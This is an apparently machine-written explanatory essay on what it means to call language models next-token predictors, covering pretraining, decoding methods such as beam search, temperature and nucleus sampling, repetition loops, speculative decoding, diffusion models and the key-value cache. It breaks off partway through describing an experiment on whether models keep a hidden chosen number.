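# Language models as next-token predictors: what token-by-token generation implies about planning, learning and agency

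## What "next-token predictor" means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is, which is why language models are often called "next-token predictors". A token is a word or a piece of a word. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a model of this kind within a larger program. To write a reply, the larger program picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply ends. Engineers call this procedure autoregressive generation. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces the idea of next-token prediction to Claude Shannon's work on the statistics of language around 1950.

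Almost everyone agrees that language models generate text one token at a time. Some people infer from this, for example, that a model cannot plan or cannot be an agent, and others dispute those inferences. To judge them, we need to know which part of the system the phrase "next-token predictor" describes.

### Tokens, context, weights and the forward pass

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Token boundaries don't always match the linguistic parts of a word. GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, and GPT-3 encodes 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". In English, 750 words come to roughly 1,000 tokens, according to Mafinyani (2026) in *Large language models*, a South African newspaper column; the same meaning takes several times more tokens in Zulu or Sotho.

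*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" as an example. Each word here is one token, and the five tokens together form the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. In a chat product, the context also includes the developer's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents or search results, and what the model has written so far of its current reply.

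The model first turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position draw on earlier positions, so in "The capital of Germany is", the computation at "is" can use "capital" and "Germany". A second component then transforms each vector further. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can write, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A good model gives "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" (the old West German capital) a much lower one, and "Paris" a lower one still.

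The arithmetic favours "Berlin" because of the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine how it turns text into probabilities. Weights are also called parameters, and GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion of them (*Words as Difference Makers*, 2026). The context changes with every token the model writes, but the weights ordinarily stay fixed after training.

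### From pretraining to use

Training starts from random weights, and the first predictions are no better than chance. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a training program runs the model over an enormous body of existing text and checks, at each position, how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The penalty at a position is the negative logarithm of that probability. In Sebastian Raschka's *next token prediction*, an explanatory page, a probability of 0.5 on the correct token costs about 0.693 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.605, so a model pays heavily for nearly ruling out what actually followed. Averaged over N positions, the quantity to minimise is

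L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token at position i and the bar means "given". The program nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers L, and repeats this over billions of steps.

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, never from its own earlier predictions. This practice is known as teacher forcing. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) mentions a practical reason for it: with the true text supplied, the model can compute its predictions for all positions in parallel.

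A base model is one that has only been pretrained, and few members of the public have used one. For her 2026 column in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper installed the base version of GPT-2 on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence instead of answering, inventing "the first president ever to resign under fire", who then entered Congress in 1887. When she added a request for iambic pentameter, it treated the request as more text to continue and produced a muddle about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents. Piper grants that GPT-2 is a very weak model, and a stronger base model would have invented something more plausible. But her explanation for the missing answer, which doesn't depend on the model being weak, is that questions in the text a base model learns from are often followed by something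 other than their answers.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it on examples of requests and good responses. Raschka points out that the next-token loss still applies here, though some developers count only the tokens of the response. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes whole responses, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a second model trained to imitate human rankings, or an automatic check, such as one that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct.

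Then the developer releases the model, normally with its weights fixed. The usual term, which Millière and Buckner use, is "frozen". A forward pass reads the weights but doesn't change them, however long the conversation runs.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, calls a frozen model on its own the "bare-bones" model. It is a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution, and it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot adds an inner loop that draws tokens one after another and an outer loop that alternates between the user's turns and the system's. People use "LLM" for both the function and the whole product, which is confusing, as Shanahan says, because a statement that is true of the function may be false of the product.

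### An objective, a form of output, a claim about the inside

"Next-token predictor" can refer to the pretraining objective, the loss L above. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) uses the phrase in this sense. It can also refer to the form of the output, since the model outputs probabilities for one token per forward pass. Or it can be a claim about how the model computes those probabilities from the context, namely that it only estimates which word tends to follow which.

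The first two uses describe engineering facts. The claim about what happens inside the model is a hypothesis, and people often reach it without showing how. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025, in a sentence that Piper quotes, that language models produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to follow. "Guesses" fairly describes the form of the output. "Not by thinking" is a claim about the inside, and it doesn't follow from the form of the output. A high probability for "Berlin" could come from a tally of the words that followed "Germany is" in the training text, from a stored fact about Germany, or from several steps of inference, and the output would look the same in each case.

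Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system lacks a sophisticated capacity because it can be described in simple terms. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They consider the argument valid if it includes evidence that a system fitting the simple description cannot have the capacity. Many readers took an earlier paper by Shanahan as a source for the dismissive view, but he now says he should have written that tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it.

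Some authors try to supply the missing premise. *Taming AI Bots* (2023), a mathematical paper, assumes that successful pretraining leaves the model with exactly the information that helps predict the next token and as little as possible of anything else. It concludes that a pretrained model contains no meaning. Even if the assumption is true, the conclusion depends on which information helps. If registering that a passage is about Germany in 1970 improves prediction by favouring "Bonn", a model that fits the assumption will keep that information.

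Others draw the opposite conclusion from the training objective. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that "predicting tokens requires understanding the world." One of its examples is the transcript of a physics student interviewing a professor, where the model has to predict the professor's answer. A perfect predictor of such transcripts might well need to understand physics. But actual models predict imperfectly, and we can't tell from the objective alone whether a model achieved its accuracy by learning physics or by using shortcuts.

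Generating text one token at a time puts little limit on what a system can compute. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that even linear next-token predictors, which are among the simplest, can approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently, provided that their training text spells out the intermediate steps. The theorem leaves open what any given model does compute, and finding that out requires examining the model's internals. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a case in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The researchers found that the model represents quantities such as the number of characters so far along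 helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Alexander concludes that the process that shaped a system is distinct from how the system works, just as people, whom evolution shaped for reproduction, are not thinking about reproduction when they do sums.

### Why the label suits a base model better

A base model is a next-token predictor in both its training objective and the form of its output. It learned only by predicting existing text, and its probabilities are estimates of how existing text would continue. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) compares the training loops for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Both make certain tokens more likely after certain contexts. In pretraining, the favoured token is the one that came next in a document. In reinforcement learning, it is a token that the model itself wrote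 in an attempt that earned a high reward, and there is no document to compare it with. After reinforcement learning, the model keeps only what McGoldrick calls the "shape" of a next-token predictor. A probability of 0.9 is now how often the model will write a token in that position, no longer an estimate of how often other people did.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reach a similar view in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* by considering how a product's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer reworked it for that use, adding colours and moulds. WD-40's maker developed it to displace water and, as far as the philosophers can tell, never reworked it as a lubricant, though many people use it as one. The philosophers group language models with Play-Doh because developers go on to optimise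 them for answering questions and giving advice.

One reader disagreed in a reply under Piper's column, arguing that all language models at every stage are next-token predictors, that later training only shifts the distribution, and that almost all the information is already in the base model. The reader is plainly right about the form of the output. How much of a finished model's ability comes from pretraining is an empirical question, and neither the reader nor Piper, who estimated that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from later work, offered evidence on it. Even a small shift, if it is towards reward, changes what the probabilities represent.

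### Four claims

Grzankowski and colleagues observe that if everyone took AI systems to be just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why anyone should fear them or hold them to account for biased output. Arguments that draw such conclusions from the label rely mostly on four more specific claims.

Some people argue that a language model cannot plan because it commits to one token at a time and so cannot work towards an ending it has not yet reached. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) defend a restricted form of this argument in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, where they attribute the fault to training. The workshop version of the paper describes a minimal planning task on which both the Transformer, described above, and a rival architecture named Mamba fail.

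Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a popular criticism of next-token predictors, which is that errors must accumulate. If every token carries some risk of a mistake, and each mistake becomes part of the context for later tokens, then long texts should almost certainly go wrong. The workshop version of their paper uses the phrase "exponential error accumulation" and attributes the problem to autoregressive generation.

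People disagree about whether a language model learns while in use, and Millière and Buckner see some truth in both views. Deployed models do not learn in the conventional sense of machine learning, because their weights are frozen. Yet when a prompt contains a few English sentences with French translations, the model will translate the next one, an effect called in-context learning.

The last claim is that a text generator is not an agent, though some writers claim that it is. The best-known precursor is the phrase "stochastic parrot", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), which describes a system that strings together words people can interpret, without any knowledge of what they mean. Grzankowski and colleagues note that this is a separate charge from next-token prediction, since a predictor might in principle use meanings, and real parrots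 do not predict words. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) addresses agency more directly, saying that a language model has "no communicative intent" and only models a distribution of token sequences. Shanahan does call a simple chatbot an agent, but only in a technical sense from a standard AI textbook, where an agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. Piper uses the word in a stronger sense, and her example is that Claude found a screenshot of a crashed video game on her computer, read the error message and repaired the code while she got on with her job.

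## How to produce a long text from a prompt, one token at a time

Arguments about planning, errors, learning and agency all depend on assumptions about how a program turns a prompt into a finished text. The program around the model selects each token, determines when to stop and handles text that gets too long. Depending on how it does this, the same weights can produce readable prose or the same sentence over and over.

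### The generation loop

Suppose that a user types "The dog" and the model has to continue the sentence. The program goes through these steps:

1. It splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary.
2. It runs a forward pass to get the scores. Say they are 1.79 for "sat", 1.10 for "ran" and 0 for "slept", with every other token too low to matter.
3. It turns the scores into probabilities. A function called softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which here gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
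4. It chooses one token, say "sat".
5. It appends "sat" to the context and goes back to step 2 with "The dog sat".

The vocabulary includes a special token that marks the end of a text. The model learns to predict this token like any other, and the loop stops when the program draws it. Programs also set a maximum length, so a text that reaches it may break off mid-sentence. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2, ending each one at the end token or after 200 tokens.

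A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes, one after another. The software stores earlier computations to avoid repeating them. In this basic form, the loop never changes an earlier token, so if the model has written something false, it can only correct it later in the text.

### From single steps to whole texts

Let x be the prompt and y₁, …, yₙ the tokens of the continuation. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the one-step probabilities:

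p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for any text. A model that outputs only next-token probabilities therefore assigns a probability to every possible text, and a program that draws each token at random according to those next-token probabilities will produce each text with the probability given by the product.

The most likely first word does not always begin the most likely phrase. In the dog example, the model gives "down" a probability of 0.4 after "sat", and gives several other words lower probabilities. After "ran", it gives "away" 0.9. So "sat down" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and "ran away" has 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

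If we add up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with "ran", we get 0.3, the probability of "ran" itself. The probability of a next token is the total probability of all the continuations that begin with it, even if the model computes it without going through them.

### Choosing a token

The simplest method is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. It takes little compute and, apart from small numerical differences between runs, gives the same text each time, which helps developers reproduce results. In the example, it picks "sat", then "down", and misses "ran away".

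Checking every continuation would find the most likely one, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10 billion continuations of just two tokens. Beam search is a compromise in which the program keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, and keeps the most likely results. With two partial texts, it keeps both "sat" and "ran", compares probabilities of 0.24 and 0.27 a step later, and returns "ran away".

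Beam search was common in translation and summarising, where, as Holtzman and colleagues point out, the input leaves little freedom in what to write. Even there, a more thorough search can give worse text. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) calls this the "beam search curse" and reports that many researchers blame a bias in the models towards short sentences. Such a bias is unsurprising because, by the chain rule, every added token multiplies the text's probability by a number no greater than one. In one of Holtzman and colleagues' examples, when the search kept 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2's highest-scoring continuation was to stop at once.

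Instead of searching, the program can sample, which means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. It writes "sat" in 60% of runs, "ran" in 30% and "slept" in 10%. Sampling gives variety and follows the model's distribution, including where the model is badly wrong. A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely in a given place but have a meaningful combined probability. If that probability is 1% at each step, a 200-token text will contain about two of these tokens. Holtzman and colleagues call this group the "unreliable tail". They gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and plain sampling soon produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge."

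Temperature is a setting that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. The program divides every score by a number T before applying softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, this amounts to squaring the probabilities, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, or about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling. At T = 2, the original probabilities become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

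Temperature acts on each step separately, so lowering it can favour a less likely phrase because its first word is more likely. At T = 0.5, the probability of "sat down" rises from 0.24 to at least 0.31, while that of "ran away" falls from 0.27 to below 0.20.

Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, removes the tail directly. The program ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold (the nucleus), and samples from that group after rescaling. With a threshold of 0.8, it keeps "sat" and "ran" after "The dog" and drops "slept". After "ran", it keeps only "away", whose probability of 0.9 already exceeds the threshold. Top-k sampling, an older method, always keeps the same number of tokens, which is too many when one word is nearly certain and too few when hundreds are plausible. The nucleus usually ranged from one token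 to about a thousand.

Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods by measuring how probable each one's output was under GPT-2, and did the same for text written by people. Beam search produced text that was far more probable than the human text, plain sampling produced text that was less probable, and nucleus sampling came closest. People evidently do not write the most probable thing at every point, so the most probable text is the wrong goal for a story or a conversation, even if the model's probabilities are good.

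### Why models repeat themselves

When GPT-2 continued the same unicorn story using beam search with 32 partial texts, it repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico until the passage ended. This happened partly because whatever the model writes becomes context for what it writes next. Holtzman and colleagues found that for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including phrases made of random words, each repetition raised the probability of another.

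After GPT-2, repetition became less severe as models grew and training data improved. It came back with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine openly available reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30 consecutive items of text at least 20 times.

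Every model looped at low temperature, and smaller ones looped more. Among models built on Qwen, one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Looping was also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues rely most on comparing OpenThinker3-1.5B with its "teacher", QwQ-32B, whose output it was trained to imitate. With greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. A perfect copy would loop no more than the original, so the difference must come from what the student failed to learn. The student is also about twenty times smaller, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of copying, but either would count as imperfect learning.

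Pipis and colleagues prove a small result that shows how imperfect learning can produce a loop. Suppose that at some points the teacher takes a useful step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. Five useful steps are possible, each right in a different situation, but the student cannot distinguish these situations. Its best fit to the training data gives each useful step a probability of 14% and the restatement 30%. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement every time, although the teacher usually moved on. When they trained small models on an artificial path-finding task with these proportions, the models looped at low temperature and much less at higher temperatures.

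Real transcripts look similar. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to sort a pair of letters. When the researchers gave the teacher its text up to just before the final loop, the teacher made substantial progress, even with greedy decoding. On another problem, the small model moved forward but repeatedly made the same mistake about divisibility by 11, reached the same contradiction and started again.

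A higher temperature gets a model out of such loops by making it more likely to pick less probable tokens. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly for this reason. Pipis and colleagues regard it as a stopgap, because even at high temperature the students needed longer chains of thought than their teacher. The largest models they tested had 32 billion parameters, so their percentages may not carry over to the biggest commercial systems. But the teacher also generated its text one token at a time and rarely got stuck, which is evidence against blaming token-by-token generation alone.

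### When the text outgrows the context window

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at one step. The prompt and the reply share it, so each token the model writes uses up some of the space. Windows have become very large, but long conversations and large collections of documents can still fill them. Mercury 3, a commercial language model, accepts 1 million tokens, roughly 750,000 English words, according to Inception's announcement, *Diffusion at Scale*. Its predecessor accepted 260,000 tokens.

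One remedy is truncation, in which the program drops part of the context, usually the oldest part, and continues with the rest. It can keep the developer's instructions and remove only old turns of the conversation. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in her first message, and the program later drops that message. Unless later text mentions the allergy, the model may then recommend an almond cake, because the conversation didn't change the weights and the remaining context doesn't include the allergy.

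In the other common remedy, the program has a model summarise the earlier text and replaces that text with the summary. The summary can keep the allergy and drop the small talk, but this requires judging in advance what will matter. An exact figure or a line of code may get lost. If the summary contains a mistake, the model will use it, with no original to check it against. In terms of the chain rule, the program now computes each token's probability from the summary and the recent text instead of from everything that came before.

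Summarising also takes time, since a model has to write the summary. ilsoftware.it's *Il modello AI Mercury 2.5 oltre ogni limite* mentions that Augment Code, which makes programming tools, uses an earlier Mercury model to compress context and select tools. Inception claims that this cut processing time from about 150 seconds to 27 in one configuration. Nobody appears to have checked that figure independently.

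### Drafting several tokens at once

A program doesn't have to run the large model once for every token. A forward pass is slow mainly because the hardware has to fetch billions of weights from memory. Once the weights are loaded, computing predictions for several positions takes little longer than computing them for one. The obstacle is that the prediction for the third new token depends on the first two, which haven't been generated yet.

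Speculative decoding gets round this by having a small, fast draft model guess several tokens ahead. The large model, called the target, then computes its probabilities at those positions in a single forward pass, and the program accepts or rejects the drafted tokens from left to right. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it, and draws a replacement for the rejected token. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) proves that the result follows the same distribution as the target's own output, whatever the draft model.

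The proof depends on the rule for accepting a token. Let p be the target model's probability for the drafted token and q the draft model's. If q is no greater than p, the program keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the target model than under the draft model, in proportion to the difference.

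We can check this with the dog example. The target model gives "sat", "ran" and "slept" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a cruder draft model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. When the draft is "sat" or "slept", the program always keeps it. When the draft is "ran", which happens half the time, the program keeps it with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. So the program keeps "ran" in 30% of all cases and rejects it in 20%. "Sat" is the only word to which the draft model gave too low a probability, so the program replaces each rejected "ran" with "sat", which ends up with 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The final probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which match the target model's exactly.

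A poor draft model slows generation but doesn't change the output distribution. If the program drafts γ tokens at a time and accepts a fraction α of them, independently at each position, each run of the target yields (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α) tokens on average. At the 80% acceptance rate in this example, drafting five tokens at a time yields about 3.7 tokens per run. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model for translation and summarising. They got some speed-up even from a draft model that only looks up which word tends to follow the last one. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, reported a speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and noted that the distribution stays the same only up to hardware rounding errors.

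Speculative decoding also works with temperature, nucleus sampling or greedy decoding, because each of these amounts to sampling from an adjusted distribution. How many tokens each forward pass produces is an engineering matter, easily confused with the chain-rule distribution over texts, which the model contributes. Speculative decoding changes only the number of tokens per pass, so it makes a model faster without making it any better or worse at planning.

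### Filling in many positions at once

Diffusion language models depart further from the loop. They start with a whole stretch of meaningless or blank text and improve it in several passes, changing many positions in each. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues survey the methods in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026). They develop such models themselves and are optimistic about them.

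In the simplest version, masked diffusion, the training program replaces a random share of a real text's tokens with a mask symbol. The model must predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The share varies from almost nothing to everything, and the penalty is weighted so that lightly and heavily masked texts count equally. To generate text, the program starts with only masks, has the model predict every masked token, keeps a few of the predictions, and repeats until no masks remain.

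When a program chooses several tokens in the same pass, it chooses each one without knowing the others, so they may not fit together. Suppose it fills in both words after "The dog" at once, and "away" occurs only after "ran". If "sat" has a probability of 0.6 in the first position and "away" has 0.27 in the second, independent draws would give "The dog sat away" about 16% of the time. The token-by-token loop would never produce that phrase. Kuleshov and colleagues give "she sell" as another example of this fault.

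To reduce such clashes, diffusion programs keep only high-probability tokens and leave the rest for later passes. They also need a way to revise, because plain masked diffusion never changes a token once it has replaced the mask. One solution is to mask some of the finished tokens again. Another, uniform-state diffusion, begins with random tokens instead of masks and lets the model replace any of them in any pass. According to the survey, extra passes raised the remasking version's score from 0.40 to 0.66 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04 and an autoregressive model scored 0.76.

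General-purpose diffusion models still work partly from left to right. They generate a block of tokens by diffusion, add it to the context and start on the next block. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 16 tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for the Chinese model LLaDA and 256 for Google's DiffusionGemma. With a block size of one, this would be the ordinary loop of generating one token at a time.

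DiffusionGemma is useful for comparison because Google made it by retraining an autoregressive model, Gemma 4, and the retrained weights can generate text either by diffusion or one token at a time. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag announced it in *DiffusionGemma* in June 2026. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) says the model finishes a block of 256 tokens in about 12 forward passes. The table gives the report's results with chain of thought on. AIME and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks.

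| | Gemma 4, token by token | DiffusionGemma, token by token | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Tokens per second | 303 (with speculative decoding) | 204 | 1,479 |

On the AIME problems, most of the loss comes from generating by diffusion, since the same weights score 15 points higher when used to generate one token at a time. On the programming tasks, most of the loss comes from the retraining. There is almost no loss on the easy problems of GSM8K. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* attributes the weaker results partly to short retraining and a deliberate emphasis on speed, so the gap may not be inherent in diffusion.

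Revision helps in some cases. The developers asked both models to work out 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning, with chain of thought switched off. Gemma 4 began with −1, worked through the sum, and then added a correction. DiffusionGemma's first pass also favoured −1, but it changed the answer as the reasoning took shape in the same block, so its finished text began with the correct −25. The developers chose this single example, and letting Gemma 4 reason first would have avoided the problem. Revision does not always lead to a correct answer. DiffusionGemma solved almost no Sudoku puzzles before it was trained on them and more than 80% afterwards, although Google's *DiffusionGemma* guide for developers presents Sudoku as a puzzle that suits diffusion. The model also occasionally repeats a word, as in "the the the", which the technical report attributes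 to using so few passes.

### Where diffusion models stand in 2026

Modern language models are still "by and large" autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time (Dieleman, *Continuous diffusion language models*, 2026). In that post, Dieleman, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also reports renewed interest in versions of diffusion that work with continuous numbers instead of discrete tokens.

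One reason is that training a diffusion model from scratch has taken far more computation than training an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. Published estimates range from 16 to 23 times as much. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), co-authored by Kuleshov, claims to be the first to lower the figure of 16 substantially. It also cites studies in which masked diffusion eventually overtakes the autoregressive method when training text is scarce and reused many times. Once the models are trained, which kind runs more efficiently depends on how many people use it at once. DiffusionGemma processes more text in total than Gemma 4 for up to about 32 simultaneous users. Beyond that, the autoregressive Gemma 4 processes more, because a busy server can keep its hardware occupied by working on many replies together.

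Results for diffusion models trained from scratch are mixed. The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* reports that the base version of iLLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 63.9 on a set of benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model from 2024. After post-training, iLLaDA scored 67.1 and Qwen2.5 scored 77.1. iLLaDA's developers attribute this gap to its lack of reinforcement learning, and acknowledge that it can get stuck in loops on harder reasoning tasks.

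The strongest claim comes from Inception, whose Mercury models all use diffusion. It announced Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026 (Hiner, 2026, *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*). Inception says the model generates 1,068 tokens per second and matches or beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 in quality. Those are fast, cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic, not their flagships, and the benchmark results are Inception's own (Constantin, 2026, *Inception's Mercury 3*). Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet trained a diffusion model with as many parameters and as much computation and data as the leading autoregressive models, so it remains unknown whether diffusion could match them in ability as well as beat them in speed.

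## What carries over from one token to the next

After each step, the program keeps the text, now one token longer, and a store of intermediate results that saves it from processing the whole text again. The text and the weights determine everything in this store, so although it can reach hundreds of megabytes, it isn't a private memory independent of the text.

### The key-value cache

In each layer, attention computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, and the value at an earlier position contributes more to the result when its key matches the query better. In "The capital of Germany is", the query at "is" might match the key at "Germany".

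Attention never draws on later positions, so adding "Berlin" to the end doesn't change what the model computed at "Germany". The program can keep the old keys and values and compute new ones only for "Berlin". Engineers call the stored vectors the key-value cache. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the cache takes up 136 kilobytes per token in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

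The model gets each key and value by multiplying the vector at that position by fixed weights (it also rotates the keys by an amount that depends on the position). Anyone with the weights and the text can therefore rebuild the cache. Qasim and colleagues had six models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, write 30 tokens by greedy decoding, once with the cache and once by reprocessing the entire text at every step. Each model wrote the same 30 tokens both ways, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache. These are short texts and small models, but the result follows from the arithmetic, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly.

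The researchers also tried a shortcut that rebuilds the keys and values one layer at a time, but it failed on Gemma. Most of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the shortcut didn't handle positions in the special way these layers need. Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, fell from 49.2% to 25%, which is close to guessing. Processing the full text normally still gave identical output, so the fault was in the shortcut.

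### Numerical noise and borrowed caches

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can slightly change the total, and using the cache changes that order. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared text generated with and without the cache on school mathematics problems, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. When the computer stored each number in 32 bits, no tokens changed in any of the 600 problems given to each model. With 16 bits, which is common because it is faster, the texts diverged. It is unclear by how much, because the average gap between the two sets of probabilities is about a hundred times larger in one of their experiments than in another.

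When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token then follows a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding on different system configurations. Over 90% of its answers to mathematics problems diverged at some point in a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format. Willison (2025) quotes a paper from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which attributes most of the variation in commercial services to server load, because load changes how many requests the server processes together. Rounding and random sampling are enough to explain why a user can get two different answers to the same question, even if the model remembers nothing.

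Some servers let earlier requests affect later ones. Suppose two prompts contain the same document after different instructions. The document's keys and values differ between the prompts because attention has mixed the instructions into them, but a server can save time by reusing the old ones. *Request Order Matters* (2026) examines one such method, CacheBlend. At one layer, CacheBlend compares the stored keys with those computed under the current prompt. It then recomputes the keys and values for the tokens that differ most and reuses the rest. The output can therefore depend on which prompts the server processed before. Engineers accept this dependence because reusing the cache saves time, and computing the whole cache from the current text removes it.

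### What statelessness rules out

If we stopped a conversation halfway, deleted the cache and moved the text to another computer with the same weights, we would get the same probabilities for the next token, apart from differences caused by noise and such shortcuts. When people call a language model stateless, they mean that the text determines everything that passes from one token to the next.

Each step still draws on results from every layer at earlier positions, as well as on the words. After a long detective story, those results may include who was in the house and who lied about it, and some may concern words still to come. The model doesn't have to work all this out again for each new word.

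However, a random choice carries over to later tokens only through the token it selects, because the program keeps no other record of the draw. If a model writes "I've thought of a number", the program has sampled the words of that sentence, but none of those draws selected a number.

### Asking a model to think of a number

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, make this point with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but they argue that the chatbot only produces answers that fit the earlier ones, so many objects remain possible at any point. To test this, they suggest that the user give up, ask for the object, and then regenerate the reply if the interface allows it. The chatbot will sometimes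 name a different object that fits all the same answers, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start.

That paper argues for this but reports no counts. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on 17 models. Each conversation had an instruction to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, a reply confirming that the model had done so, and one question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, in separate conversations.

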